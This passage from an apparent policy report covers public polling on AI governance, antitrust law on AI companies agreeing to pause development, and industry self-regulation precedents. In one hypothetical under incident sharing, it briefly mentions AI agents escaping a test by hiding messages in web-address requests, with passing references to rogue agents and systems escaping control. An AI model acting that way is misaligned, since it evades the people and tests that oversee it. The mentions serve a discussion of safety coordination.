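The best evidence comes from a survey by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, each respondent saw two invented proposals side by side and picked one. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms held authority, and whether regulation was national or international. The randomization lets the researchers measure how much each feature changes the chance that people pick a proposal. Respondents also have to trade one feature against another, which they don't have to do when a survey only asks whether they support regulation.

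Putting safety first raised a proposal's chance of selection by 12 percentage points, while putting government in charge instead of a company raised it by about 3. When choosing between two proposals, people therefore picked the government-run one about 51 or 52% of the time and the company-run one 48 or 49%. A company-run scheme with strict safety rules would have beaten a government-run scheme that favored innovation. Many people seem to care more about a regulator's goals than about who runs it.

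The averages also hide differences between countries. Respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred governments to firms. Brazilians slightly preferred the firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people turn to private authority where the state is less well equipped to govern a complex technology. Respondents in five of the seven countries preferred international to national regulation, but in the two leading AI powers, Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference.

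Preferences also depended on what the AI was for. People had no clear preference between firms and governments for AI in the workplace, but they favored governments for policing and warfare. Their preference for international regulation was strongest for military AI. Of the three uses, military AI is the most similar to a world-altering system, so these results count somewhat against a role for the companies at level 5. But the proposals concerned rules for a kind of technology, not a single decision like the one at level 5.

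### Consultations run by developers

Anthropic and OpenAI have also run their own public consultations. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI with about 1,000 Americans. Participants used Polis, an online platform, to vote on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own. The organizers set the task and wrote the opening statements. Participants could say that a chatbot should be impartial, but Anthropic didn't ask them whether it should build more powerful models or who should control those models.

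Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting rules and compared it with one trained on the company's own rules. Anthropic was not obliged to adopt any of the results, but it later added a principle about disability rights from the exercise to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

In 2023, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 through its Democratic Inputs to AI program. Outside teams designed and tested ways for the public to help decide what rules AI systems should follow, so these teams had more control over the questions than Anthropic's participants did. But OpenAI chose the winners and said at the outset that it didn't intend the experiments to bind its decisions. In a successor project in 2025, it asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to judge chatbot answers. It then compared their judgments with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave,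 and changed some passages, though it again made the final decisions itself.

These projects show that companies can collect usable advice from ordinary people about how a product should behave. They provide almost no evidence about joint authority, because a chatbot's behavior is a much smaller matter than any of the five levels. A consultation would come closer to sharing power if an outside body chose the question and the company promised beforehand to follow the answer.

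### How firm the answers are

Small changes in a question can change the result a lot. In March 2026, the same month as Quinnipiac's poll, RMG Research asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict rules that might let a country like China take the lead. Napolitan News Service (2026) reports that 43% saw limited regulation as the bigger risk and 33% chose strict rules. The cautious side led by 10 points, compared with 61 in Quinnipiac's poll, whose question mentioned no downside. Both questions are fair, but a company or politician could mislead people by quoting either result alone.

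A sponsor can also choose a question that suits it. The *National Tracking Poll* (2025), commissioned by the technology industry association TechNet, found that 55% of Americans were optimistic that AI tools would have a positive impact on their lives. Pew found that only 23% expected AI to affect them personally for the better over the next 20 years. Some of that gap comes from Pew's other answer options, since 27% expected good and bad effects equally and 19% weren't sure.

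People evidently generally think somebody should do more to regulate AI, but their views on who should do it are much less settled, and many have barely thought about it. In the spring wave of its survey, Annenberg asked 1,330 adults whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulating AI. A third weren't sure, rising to 42% among those who hadn't used AI in the past month. Only 1% were unsure whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount.

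Nearly all of these polls covered only Americans. Lundgren and Tallberg's study covered seven countries, but none is among the world's poorest, whose people a decisive system would affect as much as anyone else. Even a majority in favor of the companies would not give them a mandate, because poll respondents are expressing an opinion, not agreeing to obey anyone.

A pollster could still find out whether people would want companies to make a level 5 decision. The question might read:

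> Five AI companies have formed a joint body. One of them has built a system that could disable every other AI program in the world, including programs that foreign governments run. The company believes a foreign competitor will have a similar system within weeks, but nobody outside the company has checked this. Who should decide whether to use the system?

The answers, in random order, would be the company that built the system, the five companies by a vote, the respondent's own government, a group of democratic governments, or an international body open to all countries. Respondents could also say that nobody should use such a system or that they weren't sure. A follow-up would ask whether everyone else should have to accept the decision even if they thought it was wrong. This would separate respondents who approve of a decision-maker from those who are also willing to grant it authority.

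Half the sample could instead see a version in which the five companies may only block the system's use. If that version drew much more support, it would suggest people distinguish a veto from a power to act. Detecting a difference between 30% and 35% support would take about 1,400 people for each version. The pollster should run the survey in countries such as India and Brazil as well as the United States, since the system could disable those countries' programs too.

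## How competition law treats agreements among AI companies

AI companies might break the law by promising one another to slow AI development, even if most people want them to. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, rests on the idea that customers do better when rivals decide separately what to make and when to sell it. The members of a consortium would make some of those decisions together. American law gives them a fair amount of room to share warnings and test models by a common method (levels 1 and 2). Jointly limiting progress (level 3) or withholding a model (level 4) is much riskier legally, even if the companies act purely out of concern for safety.

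### What Section 1 prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little. For example, a baker who promises all her bread to one restaurant can't sell it to another. The Supreme Court therefore reads the law as banning only unreasonable restraints.

A plaintiff must first prove an agreement. If five AI companies each independently decide to delay a model, none has broken Section 1, even if each expects the others to delay too. If they promise one another to delay, they have made an agreement that a court can examine.

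Courts treat agreements among competitors to fix prices, divide customers or limit output as illegal per se, which means that the plaintiff doesn't have to show harm and the defendants can't excuse the agreement by pointing to good results. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason. Under the version in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harmed competition. The defendants can answer that it also helped competition, for example by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have produced the same benefit. The law firm Holland & Knight calls the choice between the two methods "outcome-determinative" for a pacing agreement.

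A limit on competition can escape the per se rule if it is an ancillary restraint, meaning a subordinate and reasonably necessary part of a legitimate joint project. Lawyers call a restraint with no such project behind it "naked". Two companies that build a testing laboratory together may agree not to reveal each other's secret test questions, but they couldn't use the laboratory to justify agreeing on the price of their chatbots.

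Anyone harmed by an illegal agreement can sue for treble damages, which are three times the actual loss. Suppose an illegal slowdown makes 10 million subscriptions each worth $1 a month less. Over a year the subscribers lose $120 million, and the companies owe them $360 million plus legal fees. The subscribers can collect the whole sum from any one of the companies, which cannot make the others pay a share. The Justice Department can also prosecute the clearest violations as crimes punishable by up to ten years in prison.

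These penalties can discourage companies from making agreements that a court would have upheld. Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a company's top lawyer has to consider years of litigation, follow-on class actions, and state attorneys general who may sue even if the federal government chooses not to.

### Private regulators in the courts

In the 1930s, American dress manufacturers formed the Fashion Originators' Guild to stop rivals from copying their designs, which neither patents nor copyright protected. Members refused to sell to shops that stocked copies. The guild inspected shops, audited its members' books, fined offenders and ran tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy. In 1941, the Supreme Court upheld a Federal Trade Commission order to stop the boycott. It called the guild an "extra-governmental agency" with its own rules and punishments,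 and held that the manufacturers couldn't police copying by boycott even if copying was unlawful.

A consortium would need much the same mechanisms to enforce a pause. The formal models suggest that a pact among rivals holds only if members can detect and punish cheating. Felstead observes that commitments, notification duties, verification and penalties also help a plaintiff prove that the companies made an agreement and what its terms were. Weakening these provisions enough to make the pact legally safe may therefore leave it unable to restrain its members.

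*Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) concerned a private body with a legal duty to regulate. The exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone wires to two Texas securities firms. It gave the firms' owner, Harold Silver, no notice, explanation or hearing. The Supreme Court ruled that the exchange was exempt from antitrust law only as far as its statutory duties required, and those duties didn't require it to punish an outsider without a hearing. The Court also noted that the Securities and Exchange Commission had no power to review the decision. In later cases, the Court has set antitrust law aside more readily where the commission actively supervised the conduct.

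The brokerage model that Google and Hassabis favor would be easier to defend under competition law than a club that three companies run for themselves, provided that a federal agency actually reviewed the body's decisions. The body would also be wise to let a developer see and answer the evidence against it before excluding it.

Companies that write technical standards together face a different danger, because they can be liable for packing a vote even if they follow the standards body's rules. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the National Fire Protection Association was considering whether its electrical code, which many states and cities adopt as law, should approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires inside buildings. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 new members to vote against the proposal, and it lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel makers had obeyed the association's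 rules, and they argued that their campaign was a form of lobbying governments, which antitrust law protects. The Supreme Court held that this protection did not apply, because people with a financial interest in the result had decided a private vote. The jury had put the plastic manufacturer's loss at $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples when awarding damages.

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could repeat this mistake. A rule that every model must be recallable would shut out developers of open models. It would carry more legal risk if the three companies adopted it themselves than if an independent board did.

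### Safety as a defense

The National Society of Professional Engineers used to forbid its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. In 1978, the Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It held that Congress had already chosen competition, so defendants can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. The Court reached this conclusion without finding that cheap engineering was safe. The precedent is awkward for Amodei, who wants the companies to coordinate because competition makes it hard for any of them to slow down alone.

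Good motives don't make a naked restraint legal either. In the 1980s, lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, D.C., refused new cases until the city raised their fees. They said better pay would improve their clients' defense. In 1990, the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal per se.

A court would have reasons to distinguish AI from both cases. The engineers banned price competition on every project, dangerous or not, whereas AI companies could limit a pause to models that failed a particular test. Clients also usually choose their engineers, while many of the people at risk from an AI system that escapes control would never have bought or used it. Felstead thinks a court might view a pause more favorably if a failed test triggered it and outsiders monitored it. But the companies would have to risk treble damages to find out whether a court would allow it.

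Judges also have good reason to suspect rivals who cooperate on safety, because they may be cooperating to avoid spending money on it. In January 1969, the Justice Department sued the four main American carmakers and their trade association over smog, alleging that since 1953 they had agreed to develop pollution controls jointly and to install them only on dates that all of them accepted. To the public, the joint program could look like a generous sharing of research. The companies settled that year without admitting wrongdoing, under a court-enforceable consent decree that barred them from agreeing to delay the equipment.

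Unlike the carmakers, who were accused of delaying a safeguard, AI companies in a pacing pact would be delaying the hazard. But a consortium could easily delay both, for example if its members agreed that none of them had to adopt a costly new safeguard until the slowest company was ready.

### The European rules

European companies and American companies that sell in Europe must also obey Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It prohibits agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking it. Unlike the American per se rule, Article 101 allows companies to defend any kind of agreement, but they must show that the agreement improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, that consumers receive a fair share of the benefit, that each restriction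 is indispensable, and that substantial competition remains.

The Commission accepted an agreement of this kind in a decision about washing machines published in 2000. Manufacturers that together held nearly the whole European market had agreed to stop making or importing the least efficient models. The Commission estimated that the environmental benefit to society was more than seven times the extra cost of the more efficient machines. This is probably the most encouraging precedent for a joint refusal to release an AI system, because competitors took products off the market partly to benefit people who weren't buying them.

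In July 2021, by contrast, the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million in total for colluding with Daimler over AdBlue, a fluid that removes harmful nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. The three carmakers had agreed on the size of AdBlue tanks, and therefore on how far a car could go between refills, and had assured one another that none would clean its exhaust much better than the law required. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the arrangement. The Commission also told the carmakers that some of their cooperation raised no concern, including a standard filler neck and common quality standards for the fluid.

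An AI consortium could draw the same line, letting its members agree on how to measure a model's ability to hack but not on how good their safeguards would be. A cap on capability growth would need the Article 101 defense, and indispensability would be the hardest condition to meet. The companies would have to show that embedded evaluators, liability or separate decisions to slow down wouldn't have been enough. They would also have to judge this themselves before acting and find out later whether the Commission agreed.

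### Four agreements that AI companies might make

**Sharing incident data** is the easiest case. Suppose one company finds that its agents escaped a test by hiding messages in requests for web addresses. It can warn its rivals and explain how to block the method without revealing anything about its prices or plans. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 then created a statutory antitrust exemption for it. Felstead argues in an earlier essay, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), that the exemption may already cover some safety research, but he would prefer Congress to mention AI expressly. The exemption is temporary, and Congress has had to extend it since its original term ended in September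 2025.

The companies would lose this protection if they discussed their commercial plans. An incident report could include the date of the next training run, the number of chips it will use and the model's target release date. Rivals could use these details to coordinate their schedules without promising to. The safest method would be to send reports to an outside body that removed commercial details before passing them on.

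**Common testing.** Companies can usually develop tests together, because buyers gain when they can compare products. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's publicly released models. Felstead suggests that they may have left out unreleased models for fear of regulators. Embedded evaluators carry even less legal risk, because a company can invite one in without consulting its rivals. But a shared evaluator could become a channel for information between competitors if it told one company how close another was to a release. It should therefore report only whether each company meets the standard, a policy the race models also support.

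A cap on capability growth raises a problem under the rule against agreements to limit output. If a company had to hold back a better model to stay under the cap, its customers would lose an improvement they would have paid for, much as drivers would if carmakers agreed on a maximum fuel economy. Holland & Knight advises that a court would see a promise to slow down together very differently from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable.

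In most cases, the companies probably could not defend the cap as a restraint ancillary to joint safety research, because they can do the research together without slowing down. They would have a better argument if the project required the pause. For example, five companies might lend most of their chips to a 60-day joint study of deceptive behavior, leaving none of them enough computing power for a large training run. The agreement would then have to end when the study did.

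Felstead applies the law to Alaga and Schuett's scheme for coordinated pausing. Developers face little legal risk if each decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure, but a formal agreement to pause could be illegal per se. As a compromise, each company could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market. Felstead also sees a problem with the promise in OpenAI's Charter to assist a safety-conscious rival. OpenAI could have stopped competing on its own, but it could hardly have assisted the rival without an agreement.

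**A joint refusal to release.** If five companies agree that none of them will sell a model that scores above a certain level on a hacking test, they are limiting output. Their best defense might be to describe the rule as a product standard. The Supreme Court acknowledged in *Allied Tube* that any agreement on a standard is implicitly an agreement not to make or buy some products. Courts tolerate this when the standard has technical merit and impartial people set it. The companies' rule would be easier to defend if it addressed one specific danger, had independent authors, and stopped applying as soon as a developer fixed the problem.

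The companies would take a bigger risk if they punished outsiders. Google and Microsoft, for instance, both develop AI and rent out computing power. If they and others agreed to deny chips or cloud services to a developer that ignored the standard, they would be organizing a boycott much like the dress manufacturers'. Since 1985, the Supreme Court has applied the per se rule to boycotts mainly when the group has market power or controls something its competitors need. Companies that own much of the world's AI computing power could easily fit that description.

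Antitrust law has much less force at level 5. If the five companies in the invented case voted to disable every rival AI program, they would be committing many computer crimes as well as an extreme form of boycott. But courts would award damages only years later, and only if they could still enforce an award against the owners of the last working system. If the companies voted to lock the system away instead, a plaintiff would struggle to prove that anyone could ever have bought it.

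### The objection to Project Glasswing

Restricting access to one company's model can raise similar questions. In 2026, Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos model from the public and gave more than 40 companies access to it through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix weaknesses in important software. Madhavi Singh argues in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition, that the project could violate Section 1.

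Her first main concern is that the partners share technical information and best practices. The Justice Department holds that exchanging information can be illegal even if nobody fixes a price. The second is that the project could amount to a concerted refusal to deal, in which companies jointly deny something valuable to outsiders. Google could use Mythos to secure its browser, but smaller browser makers couldn't. The partners included the security firm CrowdStrike but left out many of its smaller competitors. When models as capable as Mythos became widely available, the excluded companies would be easier to attack.

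The second concern depends on who decided which companies to exclude. American law generally lets a single company choose its customers, so Anthropic could probably have picked the same 40 companies without breaking Section 1. A Section 1 case would be much stronger if the partners had helped choose who got access, or had promised not to share their repairs with others. The exchange of information is also closer to the cyber threat sharing that the agencies approved in 2014 than to a discussion of prices. Singh's criticism is stronger when she asks how long the exclusive access will last, what keeps partners from using the model to improve their commercial products, and who defined "critical" infrastructure.

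She recommends that the companies submit the plan to the Justice Department for review, not that they disband. The review could limit what they exchange and for how long. A future consortium with authority over access would have a harder case to make than Anthropic does, because several competing developers would be choosing one another's customers.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay on pacing, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They filed the case, *Buist v. Anthropic, PBC*, No. 3:26-cv-10693, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs make a single claim under Section 1 (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). They want treble damages and an injunction, and they hope to represent other subscribers in a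 class action.

The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer that his rivals accepted in public. Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour, and Altman and Hassabis also endorsed the essay. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies entirely on executives' public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. It doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

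The plaintiffs also use the companies' legal caution against them. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an exemption or new legislation. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew they were coordinating and went ahead anyway. If courts accept this reasoning, a company could create evidence against itself just by asking in public whether a plan is legal.

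CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes the plaintiffs' argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". This argument closely follows *Professional Engineers*. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. Such an objection would have had little chance of success, since antitrust law protects joint lobbying.

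The plaintiffs' evidence of an agreement looks thin so far. Musk's three words don't commit him to anything, and Altman's clearest commitment was to embedded evaluators, which OpenAI could adopt alone. The complaint's allegations about private contacts could prove more important. Levine reports that these include a July statement in which executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, and a working group that had been meeting since that month. If the case goes ahead, the plaintiffs could demand the group's records. It would matter greatly whether its members had discussed how to contain rogue agents or instead when each company would train its next model.

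The plaintiffs would also have to show that they lost something. Their subscription prices didn't rise, so they claim a "quality-adjusted overcharge", meaning they pay the same price for a product that improves more slowly than it would under competition. They concede that the effect hasn't yet reached the products on sale. To calculate damages, an expert would have to estimate how good Claude or ChatGPT would have become without the agreement, and what the difference was worth to a subscriber. An injunction would be easier to justify, because the law allows one when a loss is only threatened.

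So far, the court has ruled on who must take part in the case. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration, a private procedure that many companies include in their terms of service. The plaintiffs opposed this on October 27 (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By November 16, a judge had denied the company's request to separate itself (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The court had scheduled an initial case conference for December 23. A ruling on whether the pacing statements amount to an illegal agreement could still be far off.

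### The argument over a waiver

Companies had been asking for more legal certainty well before the lawsuit. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites a request from Anthropic for guidance on what kinds of safety coordination regulators would permit. In his September essay, Amodei asked for a fairly modest waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations" in which the government wouldn't have to take part. The industry seems to have sought more in private. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes approaches to Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators tried to put an AI exemption into the annual defense bill.

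FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," according to Mondaq. He meant that the largest companies could use the two together to keep competitors out. He also doubted the companies' sincerity in asking for both, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse".

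Other officials answered more mildly that the companies don't need an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, said existing law could accommodate coordination on safety and offered to meet with any frontier developer that had a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, said that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security, and that AI companies "do not need to coordinate" to deliver safe products. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, argued that existing laws cover "dangerous, unvetted or defective products".

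These officials are right about much of what the companies might do at levels 1 and 2. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also finds more legal room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. But a company can't infer from the officials' assurances that a cap on capability growth would be lawful. Mondaq points out that talks about release timing, training investment or the pace of innovation come much closer to being unlawful.

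Kanter's claim that the companies don't need to coordinate is also open to doubt. It holds when a company can fix a defect without falling far behind. It is less convincing when a company would lose its lead by slowing down while a rival takes the same risk anyway, which is the problem in the formal models. Khan's approach could solve this without an agreement, because the same law would bind every developer. But existing law might not apply soon enough, since most product liability cases begin after somebody has been harmed.

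In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts whether competitors who slow AI for safety need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another said the agencies should not weigh lost competition against safety at all, because this was beyond their expertise and could lead companies to claim exceptions for other social goals.

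That last objection is strong. An antitrust judge knows how to estimate the harm from higher prices, but is no better qualified than the companies' engineers to decide how much catastrophic risk society should accept. It would be better for elected representatives to make that choice openly than for a court to make it while deciding whether subscribers received fair value for what they paid.

### Lawful routes to an agreement

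AI companies could seek several kinds of protection, some of which already exist. These protections differ in which agreements they cover and who can still sue.

| Route | What it protects | Who could still sue | Could it cover a cap on growth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research, testing and standards work | Anyone harmed, usually for actual damages only | No |
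| Business review letter | The particular plan the Justice Department has examined | Private plaintiffs, states, and the department if it changes its mind | Only if the department accepted it |
| New federal guidelines | Conduct that fits the guidelines, against federal enforcers | Private plaintiffs and states | Possibly, but with little protection in court |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | Actions within a plan that the government has approved | People harmed by actions outside the plan | Possibly |
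| Statutory exemption | Whatever Congress specifies | Whomever Congress allows | Yes |
| Statutory duty to pause | Compliance with the law | Few people, since obeying a law isn't a conspiracy | Yes |

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act is the obvious choice for a joint laboratory. Under it, courts must judge qualifying projects by the rule of reason. If the companies notify the government, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, so the $360 million in the earlier example would fall to $120 million. But the act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests amending it to allow restrictions demonstrably linked to reducing a risk, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability, under a process that is public, temporary and open to review.

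A business review letter is faster and needs no legislation. The companies describe a plan, and the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. Singh notes that the department used this procedure during the COVID-19 pandemic, when medical suppliers wanted to cooperate on protective equipment. It promised to answer such requests within seven days of receiving the information it needed. Even seven days might be too slow in an AI emergency, so a consortium should ask about its emergency plan in advance. The letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs, so subscribers like those in *Buist* could still sue.

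General guidelines would help companies that don't want to disclose a plan. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors, saying they were out of date. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, dissented. The agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026 and were still working on them in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Felstead would like the new guidelines to state when the rule of reason should apply to a pause. Judges may find such guidance persuasive but don't have to follow it, and later officials can withdraw it. The Justice Department's antitrust division may soon have a new head, since in July Trump nominated Adam Candeub to lead it, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

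The Defense Production Act lets the government compel production, and it also lets the president invite companies to make voluntary agreements. The president must first find that there is a threat to national defense or preparedness, and the act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure. The attorney general must then consult the FTC's chairman and find that no plan with less effect on competition would reasonably achieve the purpose. Companies that act within the approved plan have a defense against civil and criminal antitrust cases. The Federal Emergency Management Agency set up such an agreement for medical supplies in 2020.

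This route offers the best protection for a pause of those that already exist, and it includes some public supervision. But it depends on the president. An administration that wanted AI to advance as fast as possible could refuse to approve a plan, and one that wanted control over the companies could use its approval as leverage. The act is also better suited to an emergency than to a slowdown lasting many years.

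A new statute could either allow the companies to agree to pause or require them to. Felstead prefers a requirement, because a company that obeys the law isn't conspiring with its competitors. The draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress would be a small step in that direction. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. This would let the government block a release, but only for one model at a time and under extreme conditions, without setting a general limit on the speed of AI development.

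Congress may be more willing to act in 2027. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The incoming leaders haven't settled on an approach, and some have been arguing over which committees should handle AI.

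States have limited power to protect a consortium from federal antitrust law. A state can shield private conduct if it clearly adopts a policy of replacing competition and actively supervises the result. In 2015, the Supreme Court denied this protection to North Carolina's dental board, whose members were mostly practicing dentists. The board had ordered non-dentists to stop whitening teeth, and no state official had reviewed its decision. California therefore couldn't appoint AI executives to a board and leave them to regulate their competitors without supervision. Neither state nor federal law would protect the companies from the EU's Article 101, so a worldwide pause would also need approval in Europe.

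Whichever route Congress or the agencies chose, they could attach conditions to keep members from using the protection to run a cartel, with little burden on honest companies. They could forbid members to discuss prices and customers, require minutes of every meeting, and let excluded developers appeal to an agency. They could also make the protection expire after a year unless officials renewed it based on new evidence of danger.

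Lawmakers could go further and demand open weights in exchange for an exemption. Members that slowed their newest models might have to release the weights of older ones, so that smaller companies could build on them. This would answer Ferguson's complaint about moats, because the leaders could no longer use a pause to protect their whole advantage. It could also undo part of the pause, because anyone could remove the safeguards from a released model. The trade would make sense only for models that outside testers had found safe to release permanently, which might exclude the models that critics worry most about shielding from competition.

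## How other industries have governed themselves

Competition law allows some industries to police themselves. American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants, securities dealers pay for their own regulator, and industry groups for makers of chemicals and synthetic DNA have written safety codes for their members. These bodies resemble a consortium at levels 1 to 4. The closest precedent for level 5 is the English East India Company, which ruled large parts of India for about a century.

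### Nuclear operators

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident killed nobody, but it convinced the owners of other plants that a competitor's carelessness could ruin them too. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year.

The blogger Jack Devanney stresses the financial motive. Under the Price-Anderson Act, American nuclear plant owners in effect insure one another. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute, currently up to about $166 million per reactor. A company with 10 reactors could owe nearly $1.7 billion for an accident at another company's plant. The owners also feared that a second accident would turn the public against nuclear power. The political scientist Joseph Rees credits the institute with a surprising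 success in *Hostages of Each Other*, whose title refers to the members' dependence on one another's safety.

Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team of about 20 people to each plant for two weeks. Some are INPO staff, and others are experienced operators on loan from other companies. They check equipment and records and watch people work. If they find a serious gap, they record it and its causes as an "area for improvement" and work with the plant until it closes the gap (*Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, Nuclear News, 2026). The companies help develop the standards, but according to slides by Wallace for a Washington think tank, INPO makes the final decision.

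Each plant also gets a grade from 1 (best) to 5. The chief executives learn the grades together at the institute's annual conference, so the head of a badly run utility has to face the people who would help pay for its accident. Attendance is 100%, according to Wallace's slides. James Ellis, who used to run INPO, says it works partly because of numerical grades, confidentiality, industry pressure and insurance rates. Poor grades can raise a plant's premiums, and Devanney writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

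Peer pressure has failed without the government's help, however. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's criticism carried much more weight after the shutdown. INPO sent the owner's board a scathing letter, and the company's two top executives soon left.

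In 1980, American reactors produced about 56% of the electricity they could have generated at full power. They now produce over 90%. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit for this improvement. In *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), the industry association NEI also credits a strong independent regulator and the NRC's shift toward focusing on the most important risks. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10% improvement in reactors' operating performance. Every American plant belongs to INPO, so researchers can't compare members with similar non-members.

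INPO has also missed a serious danger. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold in the pressure. Neither INPO's inspectors nor the NRC's had caught the damage.

INPO keeps its plant reports confidential so that operators will speak frankly. In 1992, a federal appeals court held that the NRC could refuse Freedom of Information Act requests for reports INPO had voluntarily given it. This secrecy falls short of Buchanan and Keohane's standard of transparency. Regulators still see much of INPO's work. The NRC's chairman appeared at INPO's conference for chief executives in November 2025, Nuclear News reports, and the two organizations jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).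 This closeness helps them share information but could make either reluctant to embarrass the other.

AI companies could copy much of this at level 2. Embedded evaluators could grade each company's safeguards, and the chief executives could learn the grades together. The grades would have to leave out how capable unreleased models are, as they would with any shared evaluator.

The financial link would be harder to copy but might matter more. If a law made each of five companies pay up to $2 billion toward damage caused by any other member's model, a careful company would have a reason to demand inspections of a careless one. The contributions couldn't cover a catastrophe, but companies could have to pay for ordinary accidents often enough to affect their decisions about them, and those accidents may have the same causes as worse ones.

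### Securities dealers

Congress gave securities dealers more formal power over one another than INPO has over its members. The Maloney Act of 1938 allowed them to regulate share trading outside the stock exchanges, and they founded the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) the next year. The NASD could write rules and punish members. In 1971 it also opened the Nasdaq stock market, so it was running a business that depended on the firms it regulated.

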